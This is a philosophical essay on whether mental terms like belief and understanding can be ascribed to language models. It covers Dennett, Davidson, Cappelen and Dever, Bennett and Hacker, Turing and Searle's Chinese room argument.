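The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the same idea and tried to answer this criticism. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of nature to its circuits. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as designed and predicts its moves from its program. From the intentional stance, she treats it as rational. She works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act reasonably on those beliefs and wants.

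Suppose that a simple program is about to move, the two sides have equal pieces, and an enemy pawn is attacking the program's queen. The program counts a queen as nine points and a pawn as one. It lists its legal moves, finds the opponent's most damaging reply to each, and adds up the points. Three of its moves might come out like this:

| Program's move | Opponent's best reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
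| castle | pawn takes queen | −9 |
| capture a pawn with a knight | pawn takes queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| move the queen to a safe square | no capture available | 0 |

An observer who works through the program predicts that the queen will move to safety. If each side has about thirty legal moves, she must check about 900 positions to be sure. An observer who takes the intentional stance reasons that the program wants to win and believes that the pawn is attacking its queen and that losing the queen would be a disaster. She too predicts that it will save the queen, unless it has a better move, such as checkmate. The second prediction takes a few seconds and would hold for a chess program written entirely differently, but it is less exact because it doesn't settle which safe square the queen will go to if there are several.

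According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, people take the intentional stance because it gives the right predictions, and Dennett sometimes extended it even to thermostats. But a fiction can also give the right predictions. Navigators can steer by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, so Dennett needed some reason to think that beliefs are more than useful fictions.

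In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. One arrangement of five cells, the "glider", reappears after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps on an otherwise empty grid it will have moved 100 squares diagonally, without updating the grid 400 times. Gliders are not part of the rule for single cells, but an observer who misses them has missed something about the grid. Dennett thought that beliefs are present in people's behavior in the same way. The pattern can be imperfect,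 since a short description plus a list of exceptions may still be shorter than the full list, so people can have beliefs even if they sometimes act irrationally.

This makes beliefs more than a way to make up for not knowing the physical details. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a Spanish article on Dennett's realism, discusses his answer to an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined an alien that could calculate every physical cause and effect in its vicinity, and so would not need to attribute beliefs to people to predict anything. Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for shares. The alien could predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but it would miss a real pattern if it did not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

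Dennett accepted that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict her behavior equally well, though their predictions would fail in different cases. He held that there need not be any further fact about which observer was right. Computationalists cannot easily agree, because in their view the person's internal states would determine which ascription was correct.

### Why there may be no dictionary

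In his 1970 paper "Mental Events", the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that mental and physical descriptions cannot be matched term by term. He claimed that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, connect a kind of mental state with a kind of physical state.

Suppose neuroscientists find a brain state, N, in everyone they test who believes the corner shop is open. Then they meet a woman in state N who tells her friend that the shop is shut, puts away her shopping list, and stays at home although she badly wants milk. If the link between N and the belief were a strict law, they would have to say that she believes the shop is open, misleads her friend for no reason, and ignores what she wants. They would do better to say that she believes it is shut, and that N is an imperfect sign of believing it is open.

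Davidson thought that this preference is part of the concept of belief. To ascribe a belief to someone, an interpreter has to fit it to that person's other beliefs, wants and actions, so that she comes out as mostly consistent and reasonable. The interpreter can make sense of an occasional lapse against that background. If nothing the person did made sense, the interpreter would have no grounds for ascribing any beliefs to her.

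Physical theories also have guiding principles. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third, and a physicist whose measurements break this rule will suspect the measurements. But ascriptions of belief have to make the person out to be reasonable, and no principle of physics imposes that requirement. Nothing therefore guarantees that ascriptions of belief and physical descriptions will always agree, and an interpreter will give up a supposed law linking them before she gives up making sense of the person. Davidson still held that each particular mental event is also a physical event. He denied only that kinds of mental event correspond to kinds of physical event.

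McCarthy reached a similar limit when he tried to define belief in logic. If we know how a machine is built, we can write a formula B(s, p), meaning that the machine believes sentence p when in state s. A different machine needs a different formula, and McCarthy thought it impossible to write one for every machine in every environment. The best he could suggest was a set of criteria for judging whether a proposed B is a good notion of belief for a given machine, by which he meant that it agrees with people's ideas about what such a machine would believe.

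On this view, people can ascribe beliefs to a language model, because the standards for doing so concern conduct rather than what the system is made of. But no description of a network state could translate "believes that the file exists" correctly for all systems. Researchers might find a state that corresponds to this belief in one model, and the finding might be very useful, but they would have to qualify it if the model's conduct stopped fitting the belief.

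Davidson's argument is strong against pairing beliefs with brain states or voltages, but weaker against Lewis, whose definition of belief could include the principle that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Lewis could say that in the woman at home, N no longer had the functional role of believing that the shop is open. To rule this out, Davidson must also claim that nobody could ever fully write down what counts as reasonable. That may be true, but the shop example does not prove it. Rough links can also be good enough for science. Nobody doubts that rivers are water, even though geologists have few laws about rivers that hold without exception.

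### From answering a question to having beliefs

McCarthy and Dennett wrote about machines that did one job. Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) makes the broadest recent case for ascribing mental states to language models. It argues in three steps that ChatGPT can understand, know, believe, want, plan and act.

1. People who use ChatGPT observe that it understands questions and answers them. When someone asks it for the capital of France, it tells her that the capital is Paris.
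2. Mental capacities come connected. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. To answer is to act, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.
3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever reject a functionalist reading of this view, despite the resemblance. They treat conduct as strong evidence of mental states, but do not claim that those states consist in conduct or in any functional role. They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. It is reasonable to conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though someone could hold a knife over a corpse without being one. They therefore differ from Dennett on what a belief is, but agree with him that observers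 can identify beliefs without looking inside the believer.

They also refuse to begin with a theory of mind. People can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. They don't first have to settle what a language is, which linguists still disagree about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), instead collect conditions from existing theories of belief and desire and check language models against each one. Starting from theory leads them to a more cautious answer. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

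Much depends on whether people's observations of ChatGPT can be trusted. Cappelen and Dever say that people are excellent at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put people's accuracy well above 99 percent, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbor for a mindless object. They add that people who say ChatGPT told them something stand by the remark when questioned, which suggests that these speakers are not talking loosely or pretending.

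But the impressive record comes from easy cases. An observer could correctly sort people, dogs and refrigerators by noticing which ones are alive. Cappelen and Dever concede that if people detect minds by recognizing something that usually accompanies them, the method may fail when only one of the two is present. They reply that readers readily ascribe thoughts to fictional creatures quite unlike humans. This shows that people are willing to ascribe thoughts, but not that they do so accurately, because in fiction the author decides who has a mind. Language models are a hard case because engineers trained them on text written by people who understood what they were saying. The models' fluent answers are some evidence of understanding, but the 99 percent figure does not apply to them.

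The claim that mental capacities are connected has a similar weakness. Cappelen and Dever ask how anyone could learn what other people know if correct answers were not a sign of knowledge, and this is hard to dispute in the case of people. But they decline to say that answering by its nature requires belief. The connection is then a regularity among people and some animals, and whether it extends to a new kind of system is an empirical question.

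Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they criticize the common claim that language models are "just autocomplete". They call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The skeptic can reply that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. But if "everything" includes understanding questions, she has conceded that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to show. Millière and Buckner describe a similar error, the redescription fallacy, which involves drawing conclusions about what a system can do from how engineers trained it. Exposing the "just an X" fallacy removes a bad argument against the view that machines have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have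 them.

### Too many believers

If conduct is enough for belief, many things may have beliefs. McCarthy accepted that a thermostat can have them, and defended this by saying that he ascribed mental qualities one at a time. A machine could have beliefs without having love, a sense of humor, or beliefs about its own beliefs.

Dennett's test for real patterns gives a reason to be less willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. Describing it as a switch that closes below 19 degrees and opens above 21 is as short as describing its beliefs and predicts as much, so attributing beliefs saves no calculation. With the chess program, it saves hundreds of calculations. Dennett saw no sharp line between the two cases, only a gradual increase in how much the intentional stance achieves. He also pointed out that little ties a thermostat's states to any particular subject. If a plumber moved the same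 device from the living room to a water tank, its "belief" would be about water. Someone who thinks that the room is too cold can also think about rooms in general, other cold things, and what to do if the furnace breaks. The thermostat's three states have none of these connections. They resemble a person's beliefs only in that they guide behavior and can be wrong, as when a lamp stands too close to the thermostat.

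Ned Block's 1981 objection is harder for this view to accommodate. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers first write out every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies could be as good as any human's, but the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

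No one could build a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a store of every sensible conversation. If a person had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, covering twenty of her turns would require 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, stored conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner point out that language models do not work this way. The models memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorize is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data.

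The impossibility of Block's machine helps Cappelen and Dever a great deal, because they treat conduct as evidence of belief. A merely possible impostor does not weaken real evidence, just as a possible innocent explanation does not clear Jones. They can ask the skeptic to name the feature that the machine lacks and to show that ChatGPT lacks it too. The impossibility does not help anyone who holds that belief consists in conduct. The machine would conduct itself in the required way without believing what it printed, so conduct must come about in the right way to amount to belief. The smallest repair is to require that a system produce its replies by some general means rather than from a list. That already makes belief depend partly on the system's insides, which brings the view closer to that of the computationalists.

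### Fragile performance and training history

If conduct is at least good evidence of belief, a skeptic about belief in language models must show that their conduct is misleading evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common attempts to show this and finds neither decisive.

The skeptic may point out that performance is fragile. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorized answers. Language models, too, have failed on slightly reworded versions of problems they had solved. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, testers found that some language models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so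 that the mother had died instead.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have a capacity and still fail to show it. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and have no direct access to its letters, so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in systematic ways. After studying a list that includes *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream*, many confidently remember seeing *sleep*, which was not on it. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The failure on the surgeon riddle may be similar, in that a familiar question triggers a familiar answer too quickly.

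These comparisons show that a few failures do not prove incapacity. But the distinction between having a capacity and displaying it helps some defenders of machine belief more than others. Those who think a belief is an internal state can say that the model had the belief and something blocked its effects. Those who think a belief is a pattern in conduct can less easily say this, because each failure is a gap in the pattern itself. An observer who thought the model believed the boy's mother was dead would have mispredicted its answer to the riddle. If such exceptions become common enough, describing the model's beliefs is no longer shorter than listing what it does, and by Dennett's test the pattern is no longer there. How often models fail in this way is therefore central to this view, and only experiments can settle it.

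A skeptic may instead appeal to the model's training, for example by arguing that learning to predict text already explains the output, so there is no need to posit beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that we can usually accept both explanations. Explaining a woman's action by her neurons does not show that she had no reason for it. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, so training on prediction may be a way of learning to reason. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits any output and so does not help us predict a particular one, whereas ascribing a belief does. They allow an exception for reports of conscious experience, which a model could plausibly produce just because its training data contained so many of them.

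Another version is that the model's history rules out understanding altogether. Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that a model trained further on people's preferences may well have learned to represent what people think and want, and that nobody has established which histories understanding requires. Their reply shifts the burden of proof to Bender and her co-authors, but their suggestion about what the model has learned is a hypothesis that needs evidence from inside the networks.

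Training history also matters for a reason that does not depend on any theory of understanding. If a test question, or one very like it, was in the training data, a correct answer is little evidence of how the model would handle a new one. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this is a problem, and note that it is unclear how different a new question must be, since people also do better on familiar problems.

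Grzankowski and colleagues end by defending a limited claim they call modest inflationism. On this view, people may ascribe to language models the mental states that some plausible theory defines in undemanding terms, such as belief and desire, but should be much more careful about ascribing consciousness. On Fodor's theory, for example, a belief is an internal state that has a content and the typical causes and effects of a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this may be false or incomplete as an account of human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotion. They call a state that meets Fodor's conditions an "F-belief" and argue that it is a real mental state, though a simpler one than people usually have. The programmer's model could then have an F-belief that the file exists. Whether it believes this in the same sense as she does would depend on whether human belief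 is an F-belief with something added or a different kind of state.

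## The view that it makes no sense to say a machine or a brain thinks

Computationalists and philosophers who identify beliefs by conduct disagree about what would make "the model believes the file exists" true, but both groups think it could be true. Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein deny this because they think the sentence, taken literally, has no meaning, so no experiment could count for or against it. The best-known recent defenders of this view are the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) argue that a sentence that makes no sense cannot express a truth, and so cannot explain anything. A biologist who wanted to find out whether oysters think, for example, would first need some idea of what a thoughtful oyster would do. Bennett and Hacker hold that there is no such thing as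 an oyster behaving thoughtfully, so she would have nothing to look for.

### Mistakes of category

Gilbert Ryle called this kind of error a "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and the library and then asks where the University is. The visitor takes the University to be another building, when it is the institution that the colleges and the library belong to. Ryle thought that Descartes and his followers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as an immaterial thing alongside the body. In his view, to have a mind is to have certain abilities and dispositions.

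A category mistake, such as "the number 3 is green", seems different from an ordinary falsehood. If "the door is green" is false, the door has some other color, but the number 3 has no color at all. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Wittgenstein's 1934 remark that "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though someone had asked whether the number 3 has a color.

The philosopher Ofra Magidor has argued that such sentences are meaningful but odd. "Tom dreamed that the number 3 was green" makes sense and may be true, which is hard to explain if its last five words mean nothing. If she is right, "the machine thinks" is meaningful too, but an objector could still claim that it is false and that no engineering could make it true. Either way, the objector has to justify comparing a thinking machine to a green number. Numbers can't have colors because they neither reflect nor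 give off light, and the objector needs an equally clear reason why machines can't think.

### What behaves like a human being

Wittgenstein's reason was about behavior. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he restricted talk of sensation, sight and blindness to people and to whatever "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". Bennett and Hacker defend this by considering how scientists study states such as pain. Before a neuroscientist can discover that some brain state goes with pain, she has to identify people in pain by their cries and by what they tell her. She cannot have learned from brain scans that these are signs of pain, because she needed the signs to interpret the scans. Bennett and Hacker conclude that the link between pain and such behavior is part of what "pain" means. A person can hide pain, but "it is in pain" has no use where nothing could ever count as showing pain.

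Wittgenstein also remarked, in the 1940s, that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". This fits Turing's 1936 paper, in which he modelled his machine on the steps of a clerk. On a common reading, Wittgenstein also meant that calculating is following rules, and that only someone who can tell a correct step from a mistake is following a rule. Bennett and Hacker argue similarly that to calculate literally, one must grasp concepts, know rules and understand operations, and that computers do none of this. When a woman uses a slide rule to multiply 2 by 3, they say, she gets the answer, but neither she nor the slide rule has literally calculated it. They add that a computer stores information as a filing cabinet does, and that neither remembers anything.

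The slide rule does nothing until somebody moves it and reads off the answer, which makes it a persuasive example but a poor guide to machines that act. Wittgenstein's condition concerns how a thing behaves, whatever it is made of, and resemblance comes in degrees. When Bennett and Hacker wrote their reply in 2006, no computer could hold a conversation on any subject a person chose. A language model connected to other software can now look for a file, report that it is missing, and search a different folder when someone says that the file has moved. People learn the word *believes* partly from behavior like this. Defenders of the objection could insist that the behavior must belong to a living creature with needs of its own. But Wittgenstein asked only for a resemblance to a living human being, so this further requirement needs its own argument.

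### The brain and the whole person

Bennett and Hacker were mainly concerned with brains. In their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they accused neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the alleged mistake of ascribing to a part, the brain, what makes sense only of the whole person or animal. Just as an airplane flies but its engines do not, it is the student, not her brain, who wakes up and notices what the lecturer is talking about. They trace the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that to call the soul angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. According to the summary in Schaal's *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (2005), they conclude that neuroscientific theory is still largely dualist even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain. On this view, neuroscientists ascribe to the brain what Descartes ascribed to the soul.

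This criticism counts against translation in both directions. It objects, in part, to using computing words for the brain. A review of Bennett and Hacker's *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives examples from the book, including the biologist J. Z. Young's comparison of knowledge in the brain to knowledge recorded in books or computers. Bennett and Hacker answer that a code exists only where its writers and readers agree on conventions, which neurons do not do. Scientists can read a tree's age from its rings, but nobody encoded the age there. By the same argument, activity in the visual cortex corresponds to parts of the visual field but isn't a map, because nobody in the brain reads it.

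They also object to applying mental words to computers. They argue that it is a mistake to say a computer remembers, though not a mereological one, since a computer is not part of a person. They call it "doubly mistaken" to treat the brain as a computer and then say that it remembers.

The argument about codes counts against the view that a brain contains information as a book does. It does not apply to the technical definition of representation, which requires that a system use the information its states carry, but not that anyone agree on conventions. Tree rings are not representations under this definition because the tree does not use them, whereas activity in the visual cortex helps to guide what an animal does. Bennett and Hacker say that they do not object to new concepts, but complain that neuroscientists claim to be using the familiar ones. A psychologist can therefore keep the theory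 behind "she retrieved the name from memory" by spelling it out without saying that the brain remembers. The theory might be that a cue restores a pattern of brain activity similar to the one that occurred when the woman learned the name.

### Dennett's and Searle's replies

Daniel Dennett and John Searle answered in a book that the four men published together in 2007. Dennett agreed that no part of the brain has fully fledged beliefs, but he claimed that parts of it do things so much like guessing, deciding and believing that scientists may stretch those words to cover them. According to *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of the book, he considered the likeness an empirical discovery of neuroscience and the stretching a sign of progress. He said that a young child can "sort of believe" that her daddy is a doctor, and that part of a brain can likewise sort of believe that there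 is an open door ahead.

Bennett and Hacker replied that even the weaker description depends on what the child does, such as saying that Daddy is a doctor and pointing to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, and that no part of a brain can do either. They joked that brains are also "sort of oceans", since they have waves. The joke misses Dennett's point. Brain waves share little with sea waves beyond a name and a shape, but a brain state that registers an open door and helps to steer the body through it has some of the typical causes and effects of a belief.

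Patients whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain are a harder case for Bennett and Hacker. In a well-known experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left. Each half of the brain receives what is on the opposite side. Asked to choose pictures that went with what he had seen, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. According to Gazzaniga, the right hemisphere knew about the snow, but the left, which controls speech, did not and so made up a reason.

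Bennett and Hacker object that saying a hemisphere knows something adds nothing to the fact that the surgeons cut the connection. But someone told that the right hemisphere knows about the snow and the left does not can predict what the patient will pick with each hand and what he will fail to mention. People cannot draw correct predictions from a meaningless sentence. We could give the same information without the word *knows*, so the word is optional and may mislead, but that doesn't show that it makes no sense.

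In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries quotes Searle's charge that Bennett and Hacker were "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology", meaning with what there is. Searle argued that people may learn the word *pain* from behavior, but the pain itself is something else, and it occurs in the brain as digestion occurs in the stomach. Humphries defends Bennett and Hacker against the charge of behaviorism, since they never equated pain with the behavior that shows it. The defense succeeds, but it does not answer all of Searle's objection. The way people learn a word does not determine what science may discover about the thing it names. People learned to recognize gold by its color and weight, for example, and chemists later found out what gold is.

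Searle also objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so any error in saying that it thinks would be a category mistake of Ryle's kind. Bennett and Hacker insist that a brain is as much a part of a human being as a leg is. This disagreement matters little to their argument, because they accept that some words do apply to parts. A leg can hurt, and a stomach can digest. On their account, *thinks* does not apply to a brain because a brain cannot behave thoughtfully, and that would be just as true of a brain that was not part of anything.

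The objection is therefore stronger against brains than against machines, since a brain never looks for a file or answers a question, while some machines appear to do both. The point about parts and wholes can still be useful when applied to the parts of a machine. Rapaport notes a distinction between a language model, which is a mathematical model of text, and a system such as ChatGPT, in which engineers have embedded the model. If anything believes that the file exists, the best candidate is the whole system, because it searches for the file and responds to what it finds, while a single layer of the network does neither.

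Humphries thinks the most powerful objection to Bennett and Hacker comes from W. V. Quine, who denied that a sharp line separates questions of meaning from questions of fact. The word *atom* once meant something that cannot be split, so "they split the atom" should have been a contradiction. When physicists split the things chemists called atoms, people kept the word but dropped the requirement that atoms be unsplittable. Bennett and Hacker answer that some truths do not depend on experiment, since no zoological discovery confirms that vixens are female. They are right about vixens, but the rule that only living creatures think may be more like the old rule about atoms. An experiment cannot change such a rule by itself, but it can give people a good reason to change it.

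### Turing's prediction about words

In his 1950 paper, Turing called the question whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion. But he predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to ...".

Rapaport judges that the use of words has changed but that general educated opinion has not. In 1958, one of Merriam-Webster's definitions of *machine* described machines as unintelligent. Ordinary people now talk to language models every day, ask them for advice and even treat them as companions, and most no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction. But educated people do not yet agree that any machine has passed Turing's test, and Rapaport himself thinks that AI systems still lack important features of intelligence.

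He also explains how the word for one species can come to name a whole genus. *Computer* broadened this way in Turing's own writings. It meant a person in 1936, but by 1950 he was distinguishing "human computers" from "digital computers". In *1. The Problem*, Figdor goes further and holds that scientists already use psychological verbs literally when they describe neurons, plants and bacteria.

People can give meaning to a supposedly meaningless sentence by changing how they use its words. Bennett and Hacker concede that people could agree to call a brain conscious whenever its owner is, although they see no point in it. But a sentence in the new usage may not make the same claim as it would in the old one. Birds and airplanes both *fly* because both travel through the air. *Smart* has changed more in *smartphone*, since nobody expects the phone to understand a joke as a smart person would.

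One way to tell these cases apart is to look at which conclusions people still draw from the word. Suppose people hear that a model believes a file exists. If they expect it to try to open the file, change course after an error message, and use the belief in tasks nobody had planned for, then *believes* has kept much of its old role, and they can test whether the model behaves as expected. If they expect only that the model will issue a certain command, the word has become jargon. Turing's prediction could then come true without any machine doing what people do when they think. Counting how often people say that machines think would not show which of these had happened. Rapaport concludes that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. That may be the right attitude to the social risks of believing whatever a machine tells us, but it doesn't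 settle whether the words can be translated.

### Pretending and playing a part

Anyone who thinks that "ChatGPT told me the way" is not literally true has to explain why people say such things so readily. One explanation is that they are pretending. Cappelen and Dever credit this account to Mallory, who developed it in 2023 from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. At a children's tea party, a flat rock is the table and leaves are the cups. If the wind blows a leaf away, a guest in the game has lost her cup, although no child decided that she should. On this account, a person using a chatbot is playing a similar game, in which text on the screen counts as someone's assertion. When "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears, the chatbot has told her so in the game. She can be surprised by what she is told because the text determines what happens in the game.

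Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, also writing in 2023, suggested that the machine is the one playing a part. In a guessing game, a person who agrees to think of an object has usually chosen it before the first question, but a language model may have chosen nothing. If the user regenerates its final reply, it may reveal a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The character it plays had an object in mind, although the model itself did not. A model that first wrote the object down in notes hidden from the user would be a different case.

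Cappelen and Dever object that playing a part itself requires beliefs and intentions, since an actor who plays a doctor has beliefs about doctors and intends to seem like one. If we say the model is only acting as if it believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, we replace that simple belief with a more elaborate set of beliefs and plans. This is a good objection to anyone who means "playing a part" literally. Shanahan and his colleagues can avoid it by claiming only that the model writes what such a character would write. But that claim describes the model's output without explaining how the model produces it, and the explanation might still involve something like belief.

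Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbot users are not pretending, because their behavior does not look like a game. Children get tired of pretending and stop, and they can change the rules as they go. If a stick that serves as a sword breaks, they may decide that the sword is broken too, or carry on as if it were whole. Chatbot users never decide to treat "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a question about films. These differences are weaker evidence than they seem. Reading a novel involves make-believe, even though the reader cannot decide what happens to the heroine. And programmers do stop, when they turn from what the model "thinks" to its settings and the probabilities of its tokens. The way speakers react to a challenge is better evidence for Cappelen and Dever's view.

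### Refrigerators, guidebooks and ChatGPT

Suppose a woman says her refrigerator is angry at her today. When a friend asks whether refrigerators can really get angry, she takes it back at once and explains that the ice machine keeps turning off. Suppose she then says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London, and the friend asks whether it really tells her things. In Cappelen and Dever's version, she says yes and adds that the directions were very detailed.

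They have two further tests of whether such talk is only loose, like "dinner will be served in an hour". A speaker can make looseness explicit by adding "roughly". But "Claude roughly answered my question" means that Claude gave an answer slightly off the point, and cannot mean that it did something close to answering. Speakers can also use one verb for both a person and a machine, as in "Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question". It would be strange if the verb were literal for Simon and loose for ChatGPT.

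It helps to put a third sentence through the same tests.

| Test | "My refrigerator is angry" | "ChatGPT told me the way" | "The guidebook told me the way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker take it back when questioned? | yes | no | no |
| Can "roughly" mean "something close to that"? | no | no | no |
| Can the same verb cover a person as well? | only as a joke | yes | yes |

The test with "roughly" shows that people who talk about ChatGPT are not approximating, but it can't show that they are speaking literally, because the obvious figure of speech about the refrigerator gives the same result. The other two tests separate ChatGPT from the refrigerator, which is good evidence that users are neither joking nor pretending. But the guidebook passes them too, and nobody thinks a guidebook understands the way to London. It seems that *told* can apply to anything that gives people information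 in words.

*Understood* would be a better word to test, since no one says that a guidebook understood her question. The dialogues that Cappelen and Dever wrote are about telling, finding an error and having a conversation, and they made up the speakers' answers themselves. A survey showing that ordinary users stand by "it understood my question" when pressed would be stronger evidence that they really ascribe understanding to the machine.

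Even if the tests showed that users mean what they say, that would be evidence about the users, who can be sincere and still be wrong. To infer what machines do from what users judge, Cappelen and Dever need their separate claim that people are good at detecting minds. The tests also don't refute someone who recommends pretense as a policy. She can admit that most users mean what they say and advise them to treat such talk as make-believe from now on.

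The survey result would be most awkward for Bennett and Hacker, who hold that the meaning of a mental word lies in the rules for its correct use. If people say that ChatGPT understood a question, stand by the remark, and agree on what would show that it had misunderstood, then the sentence has a settled use and, by that standard, makes sense. The result would be less awkward for other skeptics such as Searle, who can accept that the sentence is meaningful and sincerely meant but still maintain that it is false.

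## The view that computation lacks something thought requires

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) treated "the machine understands" as a meaningful sentence that is false of anything that merely runs a program. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, and that his car and his adding machine understood nothing. He thought people were speaking metaphorically when they said an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that the metaphor comes easily because tools serve our purposes.

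Searle held that brains are machines and that they think, so he did not believe that thought requires a soul or that no machine could have it. He rejected what he called "strong AI", which claims that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. The first claim is a word translation and the second is an explanatory mapping, and he thought both fail. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers to test theories about the mind.

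### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

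Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the later ones a story and questions, and his replies answers. Suppose his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, his own language. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

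A short version of the argument, close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, runs as follows:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, whatever ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

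Since the man could follow any other program just as blindly, the conclusion is supposed to hold for all programs. In 1990 Searle gave a more general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out as three axioms: programs are formal, minds have contents, and formal operations on symbols are neither the same as having contents nor enough to produce them. It follows that no program is enough for a mind. The story of the room is meant to support the third axiom, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

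The axiom is obviously true of a program printed in a book, which understands nothing. But a running program is a physical process and, on Chalmers's account of computation, has a definite causal organization. Computationalists and Searle disagree about whether that organization could be enough for understanding, so Searle needs the Chinese room argument to show that it couldn't.

### Whether something other than the man understands

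Defenders of the systems reply reject the second premise. They argue that the man is only a component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols runs the program. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do every calculation in his head and walk out of the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either, because it is now just a part of him.

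That last step assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputed this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by pointing out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve those equations themselves. David Cole noticed how little Searle had said about the conversation. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't give the man's own height or breakfast. A second program might answer questions in Korean with different memories and opinions, and deny knowing any Chinese. If anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than the man. This version, known as the virtual mind reply, rejects the first premise because running a program might create someone who understands Chinese even though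 the thing that runs it does not.

Searle found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone does not. He added that the Chinese-processing part of the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His critics deny this, so he cannot assume it when arguing against them. They had shown that the man's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence about whether the system understands it, but Searle was right that they had not shown that it does.

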